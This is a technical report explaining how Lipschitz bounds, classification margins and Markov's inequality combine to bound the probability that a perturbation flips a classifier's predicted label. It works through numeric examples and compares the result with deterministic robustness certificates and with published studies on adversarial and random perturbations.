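# Using Markov's inequality to turn a Lipschitz output bound into a probability of label flips

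## How are output changes, margins and label flips related?

A classifier is a function that sorts inputs, such as photographs, into a fixed set of classes. A small change to the input, sometimes too small for a person to see, can change the class it picks, and many machine learning researchers try to bound when or how often this can happen. A Lipschitz bound limits how far a function's output can move when its input moves by a given amount. Markov's inequality limits how often a non-negative random quantity can be large when its average is small. Together they bound the probability of a changed prediction by a constant times the average output change, divided by the winning class's lead over the runner-up. The constant comes from elementary algebra about that lead.

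### Logits, margin and output change

For each input x, a classifier with J classes computes J numbers, the logits z₁(x), …, z_J(x), and predicts the class with the largest logit. Most networks also apply a softmax, which turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one. Softmax keeps their order, so the logits are enough to determine the predicted label.

The margin γ is the largest logit minus the second largest, both computed on the unperturbed input. If a classifier gives a photograph the logits 4.0 for cat, 2.5 for dog and 0.5 for fox, it predicts cat with a margin of 4.0 − 2.5 = 1.5.

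Perturbing the photograph moves the logits from z to z′. The difference Δ = z′ − z is a list of J numbers, and the output change D is the size of this list in some norm. The two norms that matter most here are the Euclidean norm ‖Δ‖₂, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the maximum norm ‖Δ‖∞, the largest absolute change in any single logit. A label flip happens when another class overtakes the original top class. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, also count a tie as a flip. This convention is convenient because the bounds then hold however the classifier breaks ties.

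A label flip is a change in the predicted class, whether or not the original prediction was correct. A classifier that labels a cat as a dog, and still does so under every small perturbation, is wrong but never flips. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) likewise notes that proving a prediction stable does not prove it correct. Some papers measure the margin from the true class instead of the predicted class, which makes it negative on misclassified inputs and combines correctness with stability. This report always measures the margin from the predicted class.

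### How far the logits must move

Write y for the original winner and suppose the label flips. Then some rival class j has a perturbed logit at least as large as y's:

z_j + Δ_j ≥ z_y + Δ_y.

Rearranging gives Δ_j − Δ_y ≥ z_y − z_j. The right-hand side is the winner's original lead over class j, and no rival was closer than the runner-up, so this lead is at least γ. Hence

γ ≤ Δ_j − Δ_y ≤ |Δ_j| + |Δ_y|.

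In words, the rival's rise and the winner's fall must between them cover the margin.

The remaining step relates this sum to the Euclidean norm. For any two numbers a and b, (a + b)² + (a − b)² = 2(a² + b²), so (a + b)² is at most 2(a² + b²). Put a = |Δ_j| and b = |Δ_y|. Since j and y are different classes, a² and b² are two separate terms of the sum inside ‖Δ‖₂, and a² + b² cannot exceed ‖Δ‖₂². Taking square roots,

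γ ≤ |Δ_j| + |Δ_y| ≤ √2 · ‖Δ‖₂.

So the label can flip only if √2 times the Euclidean norm of the logit change is at least the margin. This argument, essentially Kalita and Singh's, doesn't depend on the classifier's internals or the kind of perturbation.

A quicker argument gives a weaker bound. Each of |Δ_j| and |Δ_y| is at most ‖Δ‖₂, so their sum is at most 2‖Δ‖₂. The constant 2 is larger than necessary because if one logit's change equals the whole Euclidean norm, the other's must be zero. Muthukumar and Sulam (2022), in *Adversarial robustness of sparse local Lipschitz predictors*, use 2 with the Euclidean norm, although √2 would be enough.

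Nothing below √2 would do. Let the winner fall by γ/2, let the runner-up rise by γ/2, and leave every other logit alone. The two classes then tie, and √2‖Δ‖₂ equals γ exactly. Any other way of producing a flip costs more. The cat photograph, with its margin of 1.5, shows the range:

| Change in (cat, dog, fox) | New logits | ‖Δ‖₂ | √2 · ‖Δ‖₂ | Label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (−0.6, +0.6, +0.2) | 3.4, 3.1, 0.7 | 0.87 | 1.23 | cat |
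| (−0.8, +0.8, 0) | 3.2, 3.3, 0.5 | 1.13 | 1.60 | dog |
| (0, +1.6, 0) | 4.0, 4.1, 0.5 | 1.60 | 2.26 | dog |
| (+2, +2, +2) | 6.0, 4.5, 2.5 | 3.46 | 4.90 | cat |

In the top row, √2‖Δ‖₂ is below 1.5, so a flip is impossible. The bottom row has by far the largest output change but no flip, because the logits rose together and the cat logit stayed the largest. A large output change is therefore necessary for a flip but not sufficient, and any bound based only on the size of Δ will count changes like this one as possible flips.

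In the ∞-norm, |Δ_j| and |Δ_y| are each at most ‖Δ‖∞, so a flip requires γ ≤ 2‖Δ‖∞. Both can equal ‖Δ‖∞ at once, so 2 is the best possible constant. A flip therefore requires at least one logit to move by half the margin or more. The flip constant c is the number that multiplies the size of the output change, which is √2 for the 2-norm and 2 for the ∞-norm. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) proves that c = 2^(1−1/p) for the p-norm, which gives √2 at p = 2 and approaches 2 as p grows.

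The Euclidean bound has the smaller constant, but either bound can be tighter, depending on how the change is spread across the logits. If all the logits of a 1,000-class model move by the same amount a, some up and some down, then √2‖Δ‖₂ is about 45a while 2‖Δ‖∞ is only 2a. If a single logit moves by a, the Euclidean bound is tighter, at about 1.41a compared with 2a. When the whole vector Δ is available, adding the absolute change in the top logit to the largest absolute change among the other logits gives a bound at least as tight as either.

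### From input size to output size

So far the output change has been something to measure after the fact. A Lipschitz constant bounds it in advance. A number L is a Lipschitz constant for the logits if, for every pair of inputs x and x′,

‖z(x′) − z(x)‖ ≤ L · ‖x′ − x‖.

The value of L depends on the norms used to measure changes in the input and output. As Brau and colleagues note, L is a Lipschitz constant for the logits, not the predicted label, because the label jumps at a decision boundary and a function that jumps has no finite Lipschitz constant.

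For an ordinary feed-forward network, multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants gives a valid L with little computation. A linear layer's constant in the Euclidean norm is the largest singular value of its weight matrix, and the common activation function ReLU has constant 1. The product can be much larger than the network's true constant. For example, suppose one layer multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has constant 10, so the product is 100, but together they leave every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. Standard attention layers, the core of transformer models, have no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs, so builders of Lipschitz-bounded transformers have to replace or modify them.

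Even the exact global constant may be a poor guide to how the output changes near a particular input, because it reflects the steepest slope anywhere. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, observed that an ideal robust classifier is nearly flat over large regions, with sharp transitions between them. In a two-class example with a one-dimensional input, the score difference might climb from −5 to +5 across a strip 0.1 wide and be constant elsewhere. Its global constant is then 100. For an input at distance 1 from the strip, with a lead of 5, this guarantees an unchanged label only for input changes up to 5/100 = 0.05. A local Lipschitz constant only has to hold within a stated neighbourhood of the input. Here it is zero out to distance 1, so it guarantees an unchanged label over that whole distance.

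Finding a local Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-complete, according to *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025), so in practice people compute an upper bound or estimate the constant from sampled gradients. Luo and colleagues point out that the sampled estimate is tighter but comes with no guarantee. A local constant also holds only within its neighbourhood, so Muthukumar and Sulam set their safe radius to the smaller of the neighbourhood's radius and the margin divided by twice the local constant.

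### The deterministic certificate

Suppose every perturbation has size at most ε, the perturbation budget. Then the output change is at most Lε. A flip needs c times the output change to reach γ, so if

γ > cLε

no perturbation within the budget can flip the label. This is the deterministic certificate. Equivalently, the label is safe for all perturbations smaller than γ/(cL). If the cat classifier has L = 2 in the Euclidean norm, the photograph is safe up to a distance of 1.5/(2√2), about 0.53. The careless constant 2 would have given 0.375.

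A failed attack is much weaker evidence of a stable label than a certificate is. As Zhao (2026) explains in *From Approximation to Emergence*, an attack that finds no flip may have missed one, whereas a certificate covers every point in the ball. When γ is at most cLε, the certificate can't rule out a flip, but the label may still be stable.

Szegedy and colleagues, who named adversarial examples, had already bounded networks' Lipschitz constants layer by layer and found the bounds very large. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) gave an early statement of the certificate with √2 in *Lipschitz-Margin Training* and changed training to make the certificate useful. Their method adds √2εL to every logit except that of the true class. The loss is then low only if the true class's original logit exceeds every other by more than √2εL, the margin the certificate requires. If ε is too high, the best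 solution is a constant function, which is robust everywhere but useless.

Tsuzuku and colleagues found that nearly all the looseness in the guarantee came from multiplying the layers' constants together, and that training could remove most of it. On a small convolutional network with ordinary training, the computed constant was about 39.9 times the estimated global one. The global constant was 1.13 times the local one, and the smallest perturbation that an attack found was 1.82 times the local guarantee. After Lipschitz-margin training, the three factors were 1.42, 1.02 and 1.15, and the median guaranteed radius rose from 0.012 to 1.02. The factors are estimates, because the true constants were out of reach and the researchers used the largest gradients they could find instead. On a larger network for recognising house numbers, accuracy on clean images was 96.4% with Lipschitz-margin training,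 down from 98.3% with ordinary weight decay, but accuracy under attacks of size 0.5 rose from 21.0% to 55.1%.

The same paper has a variant that compares the winner with each rival separately, using a Lipschitz constant for that pair's score difference. This can be sharper because it doesn't use the same constant for close and distant rivals. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) starts from the same pairwise check and examines how rounding in computer arithmetic affects it. Later work mostly builds the constant into the network, using layers that each have constant 1, and *LipNeXt* (2026) applies this approach to models with a billion parameters.

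### Markov's inequality and the source of randomness

The certificate involves no probability. Markov's inequality does, and it needs very little: a random quantity D that is never negative and has a finite average E[D]. For every t > 0,

P(D ≥ t) ≤ E[D] / t.

If an output change averages 0.2, it can reach 1 at most a fifth of the time, whatever its distribution.

The proof takes one line, and *Lecture Notes on Randomized Linear Algebra* (2016) gives it in this form. Let the indicator 1{D ≥ t} equal 1 when D is at least t and 0 otherwise. It never exceeds D/t: when D ≥ t the ratio is at least 1, and when D < t the indicator is 0 and the ratio is not negative. The average of the indicator is the probability that D ≥ t, so averaging both sides gives

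P(D ≥ t) = E[1{D ≥ t}] ≤ E[D/t] = E[D]/t.

D is a single number when the input, model and perturbation are all fixed, so a probability statement about D requires at least one of them to vary. The perturbation may vary, as when random camera noise is added to one photograph. The input may vary, as when photographs are drawn from a population. Brau and colleagues define robust accuracy this way, as the probability that a randomly drawn input is both correctly classified and stable. The model may also vary, as when an engineer stores its weights at lower precision and their values shift. Muthukumar and Sulam use separate Lipschitz constants for changes to the model and changes to the input. More than one of these can vary at once, and one of Kalita and Singh's guarantees averages over both images and the random perturbations applied to them.

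A flip probability of 5% can mean that one photograph changes label under one noise draw in twenty, or that one photograph in twenty changes label under a given perturbation. When the input is fixed, the margin γ is a known number that can go directly into the threshold t, but when the input is random, γ varies from draw to draw along with D.

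## How does Markov's inequality produce a flip probability?

Fix one input with a positive margin γ and let the perturbation δ be random. Since a flip requires the output change D to be at least γ/c, Markov's inequality with that threshold gives the Markov flip bound:

P(flip) ≤ cE[D]/γ.

If the mean output change is unknown, a Lipschitz constant can supply an upper limit for it. The whole argument is a chain, in which each further step needs less information and gives a bound that is no tighter than the one before:

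P(flip) ≤ P(cD ≥ γ) ≤ cE[D]/γ ≤ cL·E‖δ‖/γ ≤ cLε/γ.

In *CC-Cert*, Pautov, Tursynbek and colleagues (2021) start the same way for one image under a random transformation, such as a rotation by a random angle. They measure the largest change in any softmax probability instead of the change in the logits, so the same algebra applies with c = 2 and the gap between the top two probabilities as the margin. They then use a sharper inequality related to Markov's.

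### The chain with numbers

Suppose a classifier has L = 5 in the Euclidean norm, so that c = √2, and a photograph has a margin of 3. A faulty camera leaves the photograph unchanged in 80% of shots and adds a perturbation of size 0.5 in the other 20%. The mean perturbation size is 0.1 and the budget is 0.5. Suppose also that the output changes by 2.2 in 5% of all shots, by 1.0 in 15%, and not at all in the rest. The label flips in 2% of all shots. An engineer would rarely know all these numbers, but specifying them here makes it possible to check each step.

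| Quantity | What must be known, besides c | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| P(flip) | how often the label changes | 0.02 |
| P(cD ≥ γ) | margin, distribution of the output change | 0.05 |
| cE[D]/γ | margin, mean output change | 0.123 |
| cL·E‖δ‖/γ | margin, L, mean perturbation size | 0.236 |
| cLε/γ | margin, L, budget | 1.18 |

The step from 0.02 to 0.05 discards the direction of the output change. A change of 2.2 could flip the label, since √2 × 2.2 is 3.11, but in three of every five such shots the logits move in a harmless direction. Direction can matter a good deal in practice. *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues, 2026) studies how typos and formatting changes in a prompt affect a language model's answers. It reports that random changes can shift the average output towards the decision threshold or away from it, and that on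 some tasks the perturbed prompts gave better results than the clean ones. A shift away from the threshold makes a flip less likely, but it adds as much to D as an equal shift towards it.

Markov's inequality then uses only the mean of D, which is 0.05 × 2.2 + 0.15 × 1.0 = 0.26. The bound is therefore the same whether that mean comes from many moderate changes or a few large ones. An output change of 1.0 can't flip the label, but the 15% of shots with that change contribute more than half of the mean. A camera that changed the output by exactly 3/√2, about 2.12, in 12.3% of shots and left it unchanged in the rest would have the same mean. For that camera, P(cD ≥ γ) would equal 0.123, so no smaller bound can be guaranteed from the mean alone.

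Since D is at most L‖δ‖ on every draw, its mean is at most L·E‖δ‖ = 5 × 0.1 = 0.5, and the bound on the flip probability becomes √2 × 0.5/3 = 0.236. The same number follows more intuitively from the deterministic certificate, which guarantees that the photograph's label can flip only if the perturbation size ‖δ‖ reaches γ/(cL), here 0.424. Markov's inequality applied directly to ‖δ‖ bounds the probability of reaching that distance by the mean perturbation size divided by the distance, which is 0.1/0.424 = 0.236.

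This step requires L to be a true upper bound, because the result is not guaranteed if L is too small. Overestimating L loosens the result in proportion. A local constant also works if every draw stays inside its neighbourhood. If some draws leave it, the probability of leaving has to be added to the bound.

L ignores the direction of the input perturbation. It describes the network's steepest direction, and random noise mostly points elsewhere. For linear classifiers, *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) shows that robustness to random noise exceeds robustness to adversarial perturbations by a factor proportional to √d, where d is the number of input values. For a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels, d = 3,072 and √d is about 55. Real disturbances can also differ a lot in how much harm they do for their size. When Kalita and Singh applied mild image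 operations to CIFAR-10, a standard set of photographs of this size, JPEG compression moved the images about half as far as a 10% brightening did (9.3 against 19.1) but flipped 21.7% of the predictions, compared with 2.8% for the brightening. A bound that uses only the perturbation's size and the same L for both would wrongly rank the brightening as more likely to flip a prediction.

The last step replaces the mean perturbation size with the budget, so the bound no longer reflects how rarely the perturbation reaches its limit. In the example, the camera adds no perturbation in four shots out of five, but the budget is still 0.5. The bound is therefore √2 × 5 × 0.5/3 = 1.18, which exceeds 1 and so places no limit on the probability. A bound from the budget alone never improves on the deterministic certificate. Noise without a maximum size, such as Gaussian noise, has no ε, so the derivation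 ends at the previous step, with the mean perturbation size.

### Smaller losses of margin, and the bound read backwards

The same step covers events milder than a flip. Take the original winner's lead over its strongest rival, which starts at γ. After the perturbation, its lead over any class j is at least γ + Δ_y − Δ_j, and Δ_j − Δ_y is at most cD. The lead therefore can't fall by more than cD, and for any t > 0

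P(the lead falls by at least t) ≤ cE[D]/t.

Setting t = γ gives the bound for a flip. If the mean output change is at most 0.5, the photograph's lead of 3 falls by at least 1 with probability at most 0.71, by at least 2 with probability at most 0.35, and by at least 3, which a flip requires, with probability at most 0.236. An engineer who wants to keep a lead of more than 1, for instance to guard against rounding errors, could use the bound for a fall of 2.

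Kalita and Singh checked the underlying inequality on their recorded logits. The change in margin, divided by the Euclidean norm of the logit change, reached 1.414 and never exceeded √2. As they point out, algebra guarantees this outcome, so the check can only expose a mistake in the recording or the code. *Extracting robust and accurate features via a robust information bottleneck* (2019) had earlier applied Markov's inequality to the square of the largest margin change within a ball, with the input as the random element.

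The bound can also be solved for the margin. To guarantee a flip probability of at most p, it is enough that

γ ≥ cE[D]/p.

Using the limit of 0.5 again, guaranteeing a flip probability of at most 10% requires a margin of 7.1, at most 5% requires 14.1, and at most 1% requires 70.7. Smaller margins may well be enough in practice. In the example, the label flips in only 2% of shots at a margin of 3. With a budget of 0.5, the larger margins are also unnecessary, because the deterministic certificate rules out every flip once the margin exceeds 3.54. They matter when the noise has no budget, or when its budget is far above its mean.

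A larger margin lowers the bound only if the output change doesn't grow by the same factor. Multiplying every logit by ten raises the margin from 3 to 30, but it also raises L from 5 to 50, so the bound stays at 0.236. It may be more useful to keep the margin fixed and calculate how large a perturbation is allowed. At a margin of 3, guaranteeing a flip probability of at most 5% allows a mean output change of pγ/c = 0.106. With L = 5, that is a mean perturbation size of 0.021, about a fifth of the faulty camera's.

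### Adversaries, wrong labels and repeated perturbations

The bound on the flip probability holds for perturbations drawn from one particular distribution, and an adversary doesn't draw from it. In the camera example, 2% of the shots flip the label, and an adversary who can choose the perturbation would always choose one that does. Only the deterministic certificate could rule this out, but it requires a margin of 3.54, and the margin here is 3.

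Adversarial attacks can flip far more labels than random perturbations. In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) trained networks to distinguish pairs of CIFAR-10 classes and attacked each test image. The median success rate across pairs was 90%. They then gave each vulnerable image 2,000 random perturbations, up to twice as large as the smallest successful attack they had found. Only 0.17% of these images flipped even once. The share rose to 2.6% with perturbations up to five times as large as that attack, and to 41% at up to ten times. They explain that near a flat decision boundary, the fraction of a ball of perturbations that lies across the boundary shrinks exponentially as the number of input values grows. An attacker can follow the gradient to that region, but random perturbations almost never reach it.

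Training against a weak attack can produce the same pattern. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) reports that a network trained on single-step gradient attacks withstood 88.9% of random perturbations, but its accuracy under a many-step attack was 0.01%. The two tests may have used perturbations of different sizes, but with a gap that wide, it is hard to infer anything about attacks from a low random flip rate.

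Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) argue in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* that, for medical images, the probability of a flip under random disturbances is often more relevant than the worst case, since defocus and ageing equipment are ordinary hazards. Their results also depend heavily on the choice of distribution. One network labelled 90.7% of clean tissue images correctly. Its probabilistic robustness, meaning the probability of a correct label under a random disturbance, was 77.0% for changes in colour saturation and 40.2% for motion blur. A flip bound computed for one kind of disturbance therefore can't be applied to another without computing a new mean.

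Nor does a small flip probability make the label right. Kalita and Singh found a clear case in retinal scans. One of their networks recognised only 12% of the scans showing drusen, which are deposits under the retina, and its wrong predictions on drusen scans were as stable as any others. Anyone who wants to bound errors instead of flips has to apply Markov's inequality to a quantity that involves the true label. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* does this with the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true class. The theorem is written in terms of entropies and divergences, but these combine into the mean loss under random perturbation, and the bound on the error probability is

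mean loss / smallest loss at which the label is wrong.

When another class ties with or beats the true one, the true class has a probability of at most one half, so the loss is at least ln 2, about 0.69. By Markov's inequality, a mean loss of 0.07 therefore limits the error probability to about 10%. This bound requires the correct label, but not a margin or a Lipschitz constant.

This bound covers a single perturbation. If the photograph goes through several, the probability that at least one flips the label is at most the sum of the separate probabilities. For the faulty camera, this gives a bound of 0.47 for two shots and 1.18 for five, which is again uninformative. If the shots are independent, multiplying the chances of no flip gives a tighter bound of 1 − (1 − 0.236)⁵, or 0.74, for five shots. Without independence, one can apply Markov's inequality once to the largest output change.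 The resulting bound is never worse than the sum, because the mean of the largest change is at most the sum of the means, but it requires knowing the joint distribution of the changes.

Adding the bounds lets each perturbation keep its own mean. On photographs of landscapes and buildings, Kalita and Singh's two-degree rotation moved the input by 50.9 on average and their noise moved it by 2.6, so using a single figure for both would have greatly overestimated the effect of the noise. Addition also works for several fixed inputs or several rival classes. Zhou and colleagues multiply their failure probability by the number of prompts to get a guarantee for all of them at once. *The Sign Code* (2026) uses addition to bound how often a network and an approximation of it disagree. It applies Markov's inequality to the squared error in each rival class's score difference, then adds the results.

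## When does the conversion say more than the deterministic certificate?

The chain of bounds ended with cLε/γ, which depends on the margin, a Lipschitz constant and the perturbation budget. The deterministic certificate uses the same numbers without probability. Kalita and Singh argue that Markov's inequality therefore adds nothing to it. They are right, and their argument also suggests what extra information would make the conversion worthwhile.

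### Why a budget alone adds nothing

Kalita and Singh consider the bound min(1, 2Lε/γ), which adds no information to the deterministic certificate at any margin γ. If γ is at most 2Lε, the bound is one, which is trivial because no probability exceeds one. If γ is greater than 2Lε, the bound is below one, but the certificate already rules out every flip, so the true probability is zero.

With the faulty camera's values, L = 5 and ε = 0.5, the label can't flip at a margin of 6 or 50. The Markov bound still gives 0.83 at the first margin and 0.1 at the second, which look like a high risk and a moderate one. Because the bound falls smoothly as the margin grows, it is easy to mistake for a useful one.

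The constant 2 makes the formula slightly looser than necessary. The flip constant for the Euclidean norm is √2, so the certificate holds once the margin exceeds √2Lε = 3.54, while the formula stays at one until the margin exceeds 5. At a margin of 4, the certificate rules out flips, but the formula still allows one in every shot. Replacing 2 with √2 removes this discrepancy, but the same argument then applies with 3.54 in place of 5.

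Kalita and Singh also object that the formula requires a single budget for all the operators, their term for image operations such as rotation or added noise. Their rotation moved some landscape photographs by as much as 89.2. To cover it, the certificate would require a budget, and therefore a margin, about 34 times what their average noise requires. The same rotation left all their retinal scans unchanged. This objection is less serious than the vacuity argument, because anyone who can measure the operators separately can give each its own budget.

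They also object to testing the bound by checking that no image with γ > √2‖Δ‖₂ flips, where Δ is computed from the same pair of clean and perturbed images. This check can't fail, because such flips are algebraically impossible for any classifier, even one with random weights. The check doesn't use L or ε, so it would pass even if the Lipschitz constant were wrong by a factor of a thousand. A real test has to compute the bound without using the perturbed output, and then count the flips.

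Even a test that involves L can miss a serious error, because observed pairs can show that a Lipschitz constant is too small but not that it is large enough. *Certifying Plans under Model Mismatch* (2026) studies a method that certifies planned paths as safe, using a declared Lipschitz constant for the mismatch between a model and the real system. The method first checks whether any pair of observations contradicts the declared constant. In one experiment, no pair did, even though the empirical constant over the tested region was 31.7 times the declared one. Without noise, the method then issued a certificate for a path that ran into an obstacle. After the declared constant was halved again, the check rejected it in only 9 of 140 conditions.

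Software can also compute too small a value for L. Brau and colleagues point out that power iteration, the usual method for finding a layer's largest singular value, approaches the answer from below. Stopping early gives an underestimate, which inflates the certified distance. A method that approaches from above, such as Gram iteration, avoids this problem.

### The best possible bound

The vacuity argument fails once the mean is known as well as the maximum. Let b be an upper limit on cD and μ its mean. The best bound on the probability that cD reaches the margin then depends on where γ lies:

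| Margin | Best possible bound |
| --- | --- |
| γ ≤ μ | 1 |
| μ < γ ≤ b | μ/γ |
| γ > b | 0 |

The last row holds because cD never exceeds b, and the middle row is Markov's inequality. No smaller bound is possible if, for each margin γ up to b, some distribution between 0 and b has mean μ and reaches the bound. When γ ≤ μ, let cD equal μ on every draw, so it always reaches the margin. When γ lies between μ and b, let cD equal γ with probability μ/γ and 0 otherwise. Its mean is γ × μ/γ = μ, and its probability of reaching the margin equals the Markov bound.

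This is a standard result. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026), a textbook, notes that Markov's inequality can't be improved in general. *Extremal distributions for tail probabilities of sums of iid random variables* (2008) gives the two-point distribution for a variable between 0 and 1. That paper bounds the probability of a small value instead of a large one, but applying its result to 1 − cD/b gives the middle row of the table. Knowing the maximum as well as the mean therefore doesn't improve Markov's inequality for margins between μ and b, and only makes the bound zero for margins beyond b.

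If the mean itself is unknown, an upper limit on it can take its place and the table stays the same. For the faulty camera, the Lipschitz constant gives μ = √2 × 5 × 0.1 = 0.707 and b = √2 × 5 × 0.5 = 3.54. Three margins show the three cases:

| Margin | μ/γ | Best possible bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 1.18 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.236 | 0.236 |
| 4 | 0.177 | 0 |

At a margin of 0.6, these numbers allow a flip in every shot. At 4, Markov's bound of 0.177 is correct but adds nothing, because the certificate already excludes flips. The conversion gives the engineer new information only at 3, where the certificate can't exclude a flip but Markov's inequality limits flips to 23.6% of shots.

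A very simple classifier can flip that often. Take a single input number x and two classes, with logits 1.5 − 3.54x and −1.5 + 3.54x. At x = 0 the margin is 3, the Lipschitz constant is 5, and the label flips when x reaches 0.424. Suppose a fault raises x by 0.424 in 23.6% of shots and does nothing in the rest. The mean perturbation size is then 0.1 and the size never exceeds 0.5, as for the camera, but the label flips in 23.6% of shots. A guarantee based only on the margin, L, the budget and the mean perturbation size therefore cannot be lower than 23.6%.

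As the margin rises from μ to b, the bound on the flip probability falls from 1 to μ/b, and beyond b it is zero because flips are impossible. The smallest nonzero bound is therefore μ/b, which is 0.2 for the camera. The conversion can never give this camera a 5% guarantee, for example, because any margin large enough for one already rules out flips. When μ and b both come from the same Lipschitz constant L, L cancels and μ/b is the mean perturbation size divided by the budget. A 1% flip guarantee from the conversion then requires perturbations that average no more than 1% of the budget.

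The Lipschitz constant L determines where the range lies. Doubling L from 5 to 10 moves the camera's range from 0.707–3.54 to 1.41–7.07 and raises the bound at a margin of 3 from 0.236 to 0.471. If L is large enough, the whole range lies above every margin the network produces, and the conversion is vacuous for every input.

Using a measured mean tightens the bound. The camera's true mean output change is 0.26, which lowers μ to 0.368 and leaves b at 3.54. The bound falls from 1 to 0.61 at a margin of 0.6, and it falls to 0.123 at a margin of 3. The smallest bound within the range falls from 0.2 to 0.104.

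### What keeps the mean far below the maximum

Perturbation sizes can vary, as they do for the camera, which leaves four shots in five untouched, but many ordinary disturbances vary much less. Kalita and Singh found that the 95th percentile of the distance moved was at most 1.65 times the median for every operator and dataset, except for a rotation that left the retinal scans unchanged. The size of their noise on CIFAR-10 was almost constant, with a median of 2.65 and a largest observed value of 2.76. With 2.76 as the budget, the conversion would be useful over a range only a few per cent wide.

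Mixing disturbances widens the range in which the conversion is useful. Suppose each of Kalita and Singh's six operators moves a landscape photograph by its average distance for that dataset, and a system applies one of the six at random. The mean distance is then 15.8 and the largest is 50.9, so the useful range spans a factor of 3.2, but the lowest non-zero bound on the probability of a label flip is still 31%. The conversion suits rare faults much better than steady, small disturbances.

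The output's sensitivity to the perturbation can also vary. The maximum b has to cover the steepest possible slope, while the mean depends on the usual slopes. The camera's perturbations all have size 0.5, but they move the output by 2.2 in some shots and 1.0 in others. These changes are 4.4 and 2 times the perturbation's size, while the Lipschitz bound, with L = 5, allows up to 5 times.

A local Lipschitz constant captures part of this difference. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) computes a bound on this constant layer by layer. It first bounds the values each neuron can receive while the network's input stays within its neighbourhood, then uses those bounds to narrow the possible slopes of the neuron's activation function. A ReLU neuron has slope 0 for negative values and 1 for positive ones, so if its input stays negative throughout the neighbourhood, it passes on no change. The paper proves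 that narrower slope limits never raise the method's bound on the Lipschitz constant.

Using one local constant for all perturbations within the budget lowers μ and b by the same factor, which moves the useful range towards smaller margins but doesn't widen it. Widening the range requires a mean that reflects differences between draws, computed either from measured output changes or from separate local constants for small and large perturbations.

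Harmful directions can also be rare, as the gap between attacks and random perturbations showed. Among random perturbations of one fixed size, the few that point along the steepest direction determine the maximum output change but contribute little to the mean. Their rarity lowers the mean output change E[D] but not the bound cL·E‖δ‖/γ.

Another way to deal with rare steep draws is to exclude them when setting the constant. *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (Khan, Hill and colleagues, 2024) uses a definition from earlier work, in which a function is probabilistically Lipschitz with constant L if, among random pairs of inputs at most r apart, the output distance is at most L times the input distance with probability at least 1 − α. The paper studies methods that explain a model's predictions, but the idea also applies to label flips.

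If a smaller constant L′ fails for at most a share α of the perturbations, a flip requires either such a failure or a perturbation with cL′‖δ‖ ≥ γ. Hence

P(flip) ≤ α + P(cL′‖δ‖ ≥ γ).

For the camera, L′ = 2 holds in all but 5% of shots. Since √2 × 2 × 0.5 = 1.41 is below the margin of 3, the second term is zero and the flip probability is at most 0.05. This bound is less than half the 0.123 that the measured mean gives, but it requires knowing how often the smaller constant fails for this photograph. Khan and colleagues' α describes random pairs from a dataset, so it doesn't give the failure rate for a single image.

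### Why average sensitivity times average size can fail

It is tempting to estimate the mean output change by multiplying the average local sensitivity by the average perturbation size. This can give a number that is too small. Let S be the size of a perturbation and K the output change per unit of size, so that D = KS. Then

E[KS] = E[K]·E[S] + Cov(K, S),

where the covariance is positive if large perturbations tend to meet steeper slopes. That is a plausible situation, since a larger perturbation can carry the input out of a flat region and across a sharp transition.

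Suppose a fault adds a perturbation of size 0.1 in half the shots and 0.9 in the other half, and the output changes by 1 times the size of the small perturbations and 9 times the size of the large ones. The average sensitivity is 5 and the average size is 0.5, so their product is 2.5, but the mean output change is (0.1 + 8.1)/2 = 4.1. At a margin of 11.4, every large perturbation may flip the label, which gives a flip probability of 0.5. The Markov bound on the flip probability is 0.51 with the correct mean. With the product of the averages it is 0.31, which is lower than the actual flip rate.

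A safe calculation multiplies sensitivity K by size S for each draw, then averages the products. If only separate statistics for K and S are available, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives E[KS] ≤ √(E[K²]·E[S²]), where the right side is 4.1 in this example. Multiplying the average size by an upper bound on sensitivity that holds for every draw is also valid, though usually looser. Here that bound is 9, which gives 4.5.

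### How large are the constants of current networks?

Whether the useful range includes any real margins depends largely on L. For transformers, the most striking recent figures come from Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*. They trained language models with 145 million parameters, replaced the components that have no finite Lipschitz constant, and limited the norm of each weight matrix throughout training. A looser limit gave better predictions but a far larger proven constant:

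| Limit on each weight norm | Proven Lipschitz constant | Accuracy in predicting the next token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 21.2% |
| 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% |
| 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% |

An ordinary model without these constraints reached 39.4%. The model in the bottom row matched it, but with four times as much training text.

The constant of 10²⁶⁴ appears to be far larger than the model's actual sensitivity. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, none of the model's internal values exceeded 160, whereas the ordinary model's reached 148,480. Newhouse and colleagues conclude that their model operates far from the worst case. They measured the size of internal values rather than how much the output changes with the input, so their figures don't give a direct ratio of proven to observed sensitivity. But if the logits were no larger than the other values, no logit could differ by more than 320 between any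 two inputs in the batch, and a Lipschitz constant of 10²⁶⁴ is useless for bounding changes of that size.

Part of the excess arises because overestimating the internal values in an early layer raises the limits for every later one. The attention bound depends on how large these values can become, so the algorithm first computes a worst-case limit on them at every layer. It then uses the limits to bound each layer's sensitivity and combines the results.

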